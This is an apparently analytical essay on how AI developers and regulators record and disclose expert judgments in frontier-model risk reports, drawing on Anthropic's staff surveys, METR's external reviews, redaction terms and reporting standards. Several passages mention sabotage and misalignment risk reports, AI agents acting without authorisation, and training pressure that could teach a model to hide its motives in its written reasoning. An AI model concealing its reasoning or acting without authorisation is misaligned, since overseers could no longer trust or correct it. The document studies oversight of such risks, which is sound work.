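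Anthropic also used interviews to determine why its models were improving so quickly. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. The company described the interviews as its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public. The interviewees were in effect dividing the credit for their own work between themselves and an AI tool. An outsider would want to know how many people Anthropic interviewed, what it asked them, and whether any of them gave more credit to AI.

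### A threshold of two

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page document that revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the document covered the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic again surveyed its staff. It also interviewed specialists in other fields, which could help test the assumption that AI research is a good early indicator for those fields.

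Under Anthropic's revised threshold for automated AI research, the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with a private version that METR read. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

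METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.97, and 90 per cent likely to be within a factor of 1.4 of it, there is a 47 per cent chance that it exceeds two. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that probability somewhat. Even so, "not yet" leaves out most of what the company knew, much as "none of the participants" did in February. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

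In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes high. A report that gives only the overall level of risk can therefore omit that a company's models may have crossed a threshold.

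### Twelve times or twice as fast

On the same day, METR published a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

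METR's main benchmark analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was a fifth faster than in those months, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6, so an outsider needs to know the baseline as well as the factor.

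The study also included informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Colleagues can see who chose each emoji on Slack, so the polls also lacked the privacy that organisers of the Delphi method and the IDEA procedure try to give experts.

The factor of 12 doesn't necessarily contradict the factor of two. If AI makes a share $s$ of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

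$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/12}$$

This equals two when $s$ is about 55 per cent. The other 45 per cent could include waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which experiment to try next. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because they took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. More experiments speed up progress only if some of the extra ones are useful.

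Put side by side, the productivity figures since 2025 look like a steep upward trend.

| Date | Model | Who answered | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | One of a small group of technical staff | About 2 times |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in mixed roles | Median 2 times, range 1.3 to 8 |
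| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | Technical staff | 4 times |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | Staff who voted on Slack | About 12 times on average |

Models improved a great deal over this period, so some of the increase is surely real. But the respondents and the method changed from one survey to the next, and the last figure concerns respondents' speed at their own work, so the table can't show how much of the rise came from better models. Anthropic could make future figures comparable by asking the same employees the same question for every model.

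Staff also disagreed about the cause of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR estimated that by October AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase, but called this a subjective judgment with substantial uncertainty. METR's conclusions are therefore partly expert judgments too, and the same questions apply to them as to Anthropic's surveys.

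An outside reviewer may also depend on the company for evidence. When METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on trends in earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. If the employees who answered the questionnaire had misjudged the model, METR could easily have repeated their mistake, so its agreement with Anthropic would not be fully independent.

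### When Claude rates its own contribution

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models rather than a staff survey.

A model can rate thousands of pieces of work by one written standard, which no panel of employees has time to do. It also has no job or bonus at stake. But a bias in its ratings would affect every item, and Anthropic's models may overrate or underrate work by other versions of Claude. If Anthropic replaced the rating model between February and August, that change could explain part of the increase. An outsider would need to know the exact model and its instructions, as with a simulated panel, but would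 also need the definition of "led" and a sample of work that people had rated separately.

Errors in this figure could spread into forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Anthropic has also used Claude to review its safety arguments. The August report's chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but if the model were misaligned, its opinion on the subject would be worth very little.

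### How far one case goes

Anthropic's surveys cover one company and one danger. They show that a staff survey can look unanimous when a third of the panel first answered differently, but not how often this happens elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act without authorisation, not whether a model can automate research, so it doesn't allow a comparison of the companies' staff surveys.

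Outsiders also know an unusual amount about the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic published the number of respondents and the 50 per cent limit, disclosed in the system card that five people had first answered differently, and gave METR the questions. A company that had written only "internal experts judged the model to be below the threshold" would have given METR almost nothing to criticise, even if its survey had been much worse.

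## What AI safety frameworks and laws require

Anthropic disclosed more about its Opus 4.6 survey than its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would require. Version 3.4 of that policy took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's main competitors have their own frameworks: OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google revised in September 2025. Three public-sector texts cover similar topics: the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

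| Text | Who makes the judgment | Role of outside experts | What the record contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts write the assessment; the chief executive and one other officer decide | Usually consulted; independent review compulsory in one situation | Evidence, reasoning and conclusions, every three to six months | The board, a supervisory trust and at least 200 employees; the public gets a redacted version |
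| OpenAI | A group of senior staff recommends; company leaders decide | Optional | Scope of testing, results, reasons for the release decision | The public; a board committee oversees decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Staff run the tests; company governance bodies decide | Optional | Test results and the case for the safeguards | Governance bodies; governments in serious cases |
| EU code | The developer | Outside evaluators compulsory, with exceptions | Risk estimates, test results, reasons for release, outside evaluators' reports | The EU's AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary |
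| SB 53 | The developer | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public; a state emergency office for risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Much as in California | Much as in California | The public and a new state office |

All six leave the judgment to the developer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules, which may explain why all six do this. None requires a developer to use a structured elicitation, or to publish the questions if it does.

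### An outside review that depends on an inside ruling

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. They send the report, their decision and the colleagues' criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

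Dissent among staff can therefore reach the people who supervise the decision, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish it. Employees are also a partial check on the report. At least 200 of them see it unredacted, and someone who took part in a survey might notice if the report described the survey wrongly.

A full external review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that an outsider couldn't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. So if Anthropic's staff wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold, no external review is required that could catch their mistake.

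In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI just below the threshold of two, so this rule did not require it to let METR review the report. The trust can request a review of any report, and Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review. METR's reviews have been valuable, but Anthropic mostly allows them by choice and could stop doing so.

An organisation that reviews a report can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or their superiors. These people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic looks for reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on work for AI companies, and the trust must approve its choice. No such conditions apply to the employees whose judgments the report relies on, and Anthropic doesn't have to describe their interests.

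The reviewers must say whether they disagree with any of the main claims, and why. However, the report goes to the board only after the chief executive has approved it, and the reviewers get it within a week of the board receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment, so their objections normally arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it may later require the reviewers to finish before the board's own review.

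The timing matters less for a standing assessment of all of a company's models than for a single release. Anthropic published the expert ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1 in a system card, but the company's rules on external review apply only to risk reports.

### Optional experts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across OpenAI, approves the company's account of how each danger could lead to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or adding protections, but company leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI uses feedback from academics, independent specialists and the US government "where appropriate" when it decides which dangers to track. The group may also ask for an independent opinion on the evidence about a particular model.

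The framework does little to help outsiders find out who made a judgment. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If OpenAI had been required to list the number and roles of the people who assessed each model, readers could have compared the lists from before and after July.

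Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company also planned to create a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cybersecurity practitioners from outside the company would work closely with its teams. A standing council is easier to report on than scattered conversations because it has a fixed membership and can keep minutes. Its members may come to depend on the company for access and prestige, which is one reason to publish any payments to them and how long each member serves.

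Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows similar discretion. Staff test models for early signs that a model is approaching a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold. The company may use outside evaluators if it needs their expertise. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches such a level and poses a serious risk to the public that safeguards don't address.

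In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Tests can show which systems a model broke into, but someone still has to judge whether those systems were hardened enough and whether there were enough of them to count as "many".

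### Thresholds as questions to experts

A threshold's definition is in effect the question staff answer when they decide whether a model has reached it, so small differences in wording matter. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The thresholds concern different weapons, but a model's help would generally look larger against the 2021 baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research if its effect, compared with 2024, equals that of giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Nobody can measure that effect directly, and METR's trial with programmers gives reason to doubt that people can estimate it accurately.

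Anthropic defines its own research threshold more exactly. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as in two normal ones. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, and at double the pace it would grow by

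$$9^2 = 81$$

times. An employee who took "double" to mean 18 times would think the threshold was much closer than it is.

A change in July 2026 made another misreading possible. Suppose progress without AI tools has slowed to half its former pace because the easy improvements have run out, and AI then doubles it. The overall pace is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, the same as before. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because AI is only offsetting a slowdown. But an employee asked whether AI had doubled the pace of research could truthfully say yes. Readers therefore need to know the question staff answered as well as the threshold it was meant to assess.

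Reports of expert judgment also need to include the date, because threshold definitions change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, changing the research threshold in April and July and the novel weapons threshold in May. Anthropic concedes that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Revising a bad definition is better than keeping it, but two surveys conducted a few months apart may have used the same threshold name for different things.

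### What the public rules add

The EU code is the most demanding of the public texts. Developers must have independent outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but the estimate can be a number, a position on a grid or a word such as "moderate". The code lists expert interviews and panels among several optional sources of information. Developers must justify accepting the remaining risk in their reports to the AI Office and state whether outside input affected the decision.

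Suppose a company asks five engineers about a risk. Two call it low, two moderate and one critical, and the company reports "moderate". The code does not specifically require the company to include the five answers, though the AI Office could ask for them. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has appointed independent experts to a scientific panel under the AI Act, which the office can consult. The panel's work includes methods of risk assessment, so it is well placed to ask for such details, and it will need to keep the same kind of record of its own judgments.

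SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A summary can be accurate without specifying whether that involvement was one consultant for an afternoon or a team for two months.

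California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is useful, but without a rule on what to disclose, it may encourage vagueness, because companies that give details are mainly the ones that risk being penalized for mistakes.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It includes outside expert input and applies the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to these legal duties. Readers who want to know how OpenAI uses experts therefore need to compare two documents, one of which may soon change.

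### STREAM and the people behind a test score

The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous AI abilities is voluntary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Its three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist by Righetti, combined their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts, some at AI companies. Five people then used a late draft to score two real model reports, and this exercise showed where readers interpreted the criteria differently. The medical checklists were based on votes about which items mattered, and such votes can't reveal differences in interpretation.

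Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full-credit level, worth one point. For example, a developer meets the minimum on one criterion by stating whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also state which scores would count, why, and whether it chose them before running the test. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against a dangerous level of laboratory skill. A higher score would only be a reason for further tests.

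If people grade a model's answers, STREAM requires the developer to describe who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed with one another. If the developer compares the model with human performance, it must describe:

- who took the test and how it recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's
- how it got them to perform at their best

A developer with no human comparison has to explain why and offer another reference point. These criteria would show, for instance, whether the "experts" a model outperformed were virologists or biology students.

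STREAM also has separate criteria for agreement between graders and for "notable disagreements" about what the results mean. Suppose two graders mark 50 answers and agree on 45. Their agreement of 90 per cent suggests that the test score is reliable, but they could still disagree completely on whether that score means the model could help someone make a weapon. A test with human graders and a human comparison has 23 applicable criteria, so a developer that ignored the second criterion could still earn 22 points out of 23.

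Only information in the document itself counts towards the score. This rule is sensible because anyone who read only the risk report on Opus 4.6 would have missed the change of answers that Anthropic disclosed in the system card.

STREAM's main limitation for expert judgment is its scope. McCaslin and colleagues designed the first version for question-and-answer tests, and they warn that it isn't sufficient for exercises in which people work with a model. The ratings that mattered most in deciding whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2 came from such an exercise. STREAM also has no criterion for reporting the probabilities experts give, how the organisers combined them, or whether any expert changed their answer. A developer could therefore get full marks for reporting its virology tests while saying almost nothing about the panel that interpreted the scores.

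### Agreement on how to report evaluations

Evals-Consensus, a broader attempt at a standard, came out in 2026. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as a Delphi study with a preregistered protocol and participants from government, academia, industry and evaluation organisations. By June it had issued its first guidance on how to design, document, maintain and report evaluations. The study's 121 participants, in four groups, agreed on 27 of 32 proposed practices.

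That total is weak evidence that companies, auditors and regulators agree with one another. Suppose 20 of the 121 worked for AI companies, and all 20 rejected a practice everyone else supported. Support would still be 83 per cent, enough to pass under the medical panels' rules, even though the companies would have to follow the practice. A split between groups is probably more informative to a regulator than the number of practices that passed, because it shows where voluntary guidance is likely to fail.

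The starting list also matters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices whose findings went into a Delphi study on evaluation standards, apparently this one. Two reviewers worked on each step to limit bias, but the review drew on highly cited work and may have missed newer ideas. Structured elicitation is still rare in AI safety, so few highly cited papers would have discussed how to report it.

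*Audit Cards* (2025) deals more directly with the people involved, and would have auditors report their expertise, their background and how others reviewed their work. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes an effort to make biological evaluations comparable between organisations and countries. The paper separates what an evaluation examined from what its findings can establish. The same distinction would help with expert panels, because a panel's rating of a model's usefulness is not an estimate of the probability of an attack. Government bodies are also working on the subject. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), is part of a series by an international network of AI evaluation bodies.

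### The requirements side by side

In the table below, "required" means that a document must include the item to comply fully with the text, even if the text is voluntary. ACCORD is the medical checklist for consensus studies. The section numbers in the last column refer to Anthropic's policy, the most detailed of the company frameworks.

| Item | ACCORD | EFSA guidance | STREAM | EU code | Company frameworks |
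|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel composition | Required (panel selection) | Required (result report) | Required for graders and human comparison groups (2.iv-a, 5.i-a) | Absent; panels are optional (Measure 3.1) | Absent for staff; criteria for outside reviewers (3.6.1) |
| Question wording | Required (questions and answer options) | Required (result report) | Required for one sample test question (1.iii) | Absent for experts; tests only (Measure 7.3) | Absent |
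| Rounds | Required (steps and feedback) | Required (technical support document) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent | Absent | Encouraged (separate results for opposing groups) | Required (2.iv-c, 6.v) | Absent | Required of outside reviewers only (3.6.3) |
| Aggregation | Required (definition of consensus) | Required (result report) | Absent for expert judgments; scoring method for tests (2.ii) | Absent; format of the estimate only (Measure 3.4) | Absent |
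| Conflicts of interest | Required (separate item) | Partly required (affiliations in result report) | Absent | Required for outside evaluators only (Appendix 3.5) | Required for outside reviewers only (3.6.1) |
| Evidence given to the panel | Required (evidence summary) | Required (technical support document) | Partly required for human comparison groups (5.i-c) | Absent | Absent for staff; outside reviewers get the full report (3.6.2) |
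| Date of the judgments | Required (timing of each step) | Implied by the dated report | Absent; model version only (3.i) | Absent | Absent; date the risk report covers (3.1) |

The rows on rounds and aggregation have the largest gaps. ACCORD and EFSA both cover repeated questioning, but no AI text in the table would have required Anthropic to disclose that it questioned five of its 16 employees again. None of the AI texts would require a company to say whether it used a mean or a median either, although that choice alone determined whether the company in the earlier five-expert example could release its model.

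Anthropic and the EU code both have rules on conflicts of interest, but the rules cover only the outsiders who check the company's judgment. Neither text requires any disclosure about the employees who make that judgment, though they have a more obvious interest in the outcome. Barring employees from the panel would be unreasonable, since they know the models best. Reporting what share of the panel owned company stock or worked on the product would be a modest addition.

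Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That review can't make up for these gaps because it only checks compliance with rules that already exist. Established risk management standards do include recording and reporting as ongoing activities. Ziosi and colleagues left those activities out of their survey of open problems in frontier AI to keep it manageable, so recording and reporting have received less attention than the estimates themselves.

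### The case for leaving developers discretion

Anthropic has some evidence that detailed rules can backfire. Its first policy required a full set of evaluations every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to repeat tests instead of improving them. It extended the interval to six months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also reported that some evaluations had finished three days late. In another case, staff had replaced a placeholder test with a better one, although the policy arguably required them to amend its text first. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A strict regulator might have spent time on them instead of on the quality of the tests, which mattered more.

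Fixing the method for expert panels in law could cause the same problem. If a 2024 law had required three-round Delphi panels, companies might now be running slow panels on models that they replace within weeks. The law might also have ruled out methods that nobody had tried yet. Similarly, Anthropic says it no longer fixes its tests in advance because they could miss new risks or raise alarms when a model is still far from dangerous.

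These are good arguments against prescribing how a company consults experts, but they don't apply to reporting what it did. A company that used one round of consultation can say so in a sentence, and it already has the questions and answers. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of STREAM's criteria take only a few sentences to meet. They designed the standard to add little work to a well-run evaluation, partly because developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules.

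A stronger objection is that disclosure changes behaviour. A company that has to publish every dissenting answer from a formal panel may prefer a few conversations that leave no answers to publish. Employees may also soften their views if they expect to read them in the press. Replacing names with neutral codes can reduce the second problem, at least on larger panels. The first is harder to solve, because a rule that covers only structured elicitation gives companies a reason not to use it. Any requirement would have to cover informal advice too, even if a company can report only that it spoke to four specialists without asking them a common question or recording their answers.

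Companies can also make a decision less dependent on expert judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that new models had crossed its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not staff thought the model had crossed the threshold. But these reports also contain judgments about how likely a model is to cause harm, so readers still need to know who made those judgments and how.

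## What can be published, and what only a reviewer should see

Publishing some of that information could do harm. A question about a weapon may name the step that attackers find hardest. A briefing may reveal how the company trains its models, and an expert who gives an alarming answer may lose a client. These are good reasons to withhold parts of the record, but not all of it.

### Dangerous detail

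Suppose a panel of twelve experts disagrees about whether a model could help someone make a virus. To explain their answers properly, the experts have to say which laboratory steps beginners usually fail at and how the model might help with them. Together, the twelve explanations would show an attacker what to work on, and nobody can take them back once they are public.

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament had this worry. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they kept some questions out of the main round, where participants wrote down their reasons and debated them. These questions asked whether a natural or engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity or cause extinction. Participants answered them in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

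The organisers could still publish the questions and the median answers. After the tournament, the biology experts' median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.01 per cent. Nobody can look up why the two groups differed a hundredfold. The experts' median had risen slightly since the first survey, but only 7 of the 14 experts answered the second one, so the rise may only reflect which experts responded.

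Not everything about biology had to be secret, though. Questions on laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons stayed in the main round, and Williams quotes participants' arguments, such as the difficulty of aiming a biological weapon at its intended target. That argument supports a low estimate without giving an attacker practical help. Organisers could therefore ask each expert for a full explanation and a short one that is safe to publish, and have a reviewer confirm that the short one is faithful to the full one.

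### Trade secrets

A commercial reason for secrecy can also be a safety reason. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing evidence of the danger could increase it by helping other developers move faster. When METR published its study of the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. According to METR, the company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

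Commercial secrecy is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from everyone. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, answered the same day that commercial secrecy does not rule out showing the text to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

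Byrne is right in principle, but every extra copy increases the risk of theft. In an update on its security, METR (2026) reported two near misses. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A company could reduce this risk by having reviewers read the most sensitive pages on its own premises, without taking copies.

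Confidential access can also improve what the public reads. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of factual assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published the checklist's questions but not Anthropic's answers.

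METR judges redactions by their scope, the reason given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text matters to any disagreement between METR and the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, applies these tests to five redacted passages. METR accepted all five on balance but thought Anthropic could publish part of one with little downside. METR also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.

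These tests don't cover information that a company never put in the document, so a report with no redactions can disclose less than a heavily redacted one. The automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

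Very little of a panel's record is a trade secret. A competitor can't improve its models by learning that twelve virologists answered twice and that the organisers used a median. Trade secrets are more likely to be in the briefing material, such as details of how the company filters its training data.

### Fear and candour

An outside expert who depends on AI companies or governments for work may be afraid to give a very high or very low answer. EFSA lists answers under codes instead of names, which deals with much of this problem.

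Publishing answers under codes instead of names does less to protect employees, who may fear their employer more than they fear the public. If the company runs the survey, it knows who said what. An outside organisation could collect the answers, keep the list that links names to codes, and give the company only the coded results. It could also ask any follow-up questions, so that employees don't have to defend inconvenient answers to a manager.

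In 2025 METR tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. Suppose that one in five of the employees who knew the subject would have contradicted an answer. If METR chose employees from this group at random, it would miss the problem 80 per cent of the time with one interview and about 11 per cent of the time with ten ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). Volunteers aren't a random sample, however, and the employees with the most to say may be the most reluctant to come forward.

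Even experts who feel safe may behave differently if they expect their dissent to be published. Some may give more moderate answers to avoid standing out, and others may exaggerate to attract attention. This is the hardest objection to address, because a record full of cautious, similar answers would look like real agreement.

But secrecy also distorts answers. If only the group result will be published, organisers can press a dissenter to reconsider without anyone outside knowing. It seems better to promise experts that nobody will publish who gave which answer than to promise that the answers will stay secret. Organisers should explain the promise and its limits before the first round.

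### How METR's terms changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how a company and a reviewer can divide control over what gets published. The terms changed considerably in just over a year.

| Date | Subject of METR's review | Anthropic's control over the text | What changed before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by AI models | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing at Anthropic's request |
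| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Redaction and a general veto | METR made one minor point less revealing |
| April 2026 | Automated research, February risk report | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August risk report | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August risk report; pace of Anthropic's research | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence on the pace of research |

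A company with a general veto can stop an entire review from being published. Nothing in the published reviews suggests that Anthropic used this power, but a suppressed review would not be among them. The best protection was that Anthropic separately allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed.

The terms became a public dispute in October 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The next day, 14 October, METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment. When METR applied that approach in November, the company could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended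 significantly on the redacted material.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement but was still subject to Anthropic's veto under the old terms, because work on it had started before the announcement.

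The heaviest redactions came after the veto ended. A reviewer who sees more secrets has more to leave out, so this isn't necessarily a step backwards. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Judging a company's openness requires knowing how much the reviewer saw as well as how much was redacted.

Readers who are told that redactions mattered don't know whether the missing evidence would have made them more or less worried. They can more easily use a statement that redactions did not matter, like the one METR made in its pilot study of four AI companies. METR said that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Sato, who works at METR, gave a similar assurance about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, for which METR had left out some details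 and specific wording of its checklist. Readers still have to trust METR's view of what is important.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outsiders generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This argument applies strongly to expert panels, because if the public sees only a reviewer's approval, it still has to rely on an unexplained judgment, the reviewer's instead of the panel's.

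### Who selects and pays the experts

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Employees who own shares would not meet this standard, so a company that puts them on a panel should check their answers against those of people with nothing to gain.

Outside experts can have conflicts too, especially if the company chooses and pays them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay for the work, though it said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses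 adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's success beyond this contract.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its November study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Free access is a much smaller conflict of interest than a consultancy fee. But METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to do such work again, and a list of payments would not show that dependence.

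The choice of panel members can matter more than money. Suppose a field has 30 qualified specialists, 10 of whom think a model is dangerous. If the organisers chose three at random, there would be a 28 per cent chance that the panel included none of those 10. With twelve, the chance would be about 0.15 per cent. A panel of twelve with no worried members would therefore suggest that someone had deliberately left them out, but an outsider could notice this only with the members' names and some knowledge of the field.

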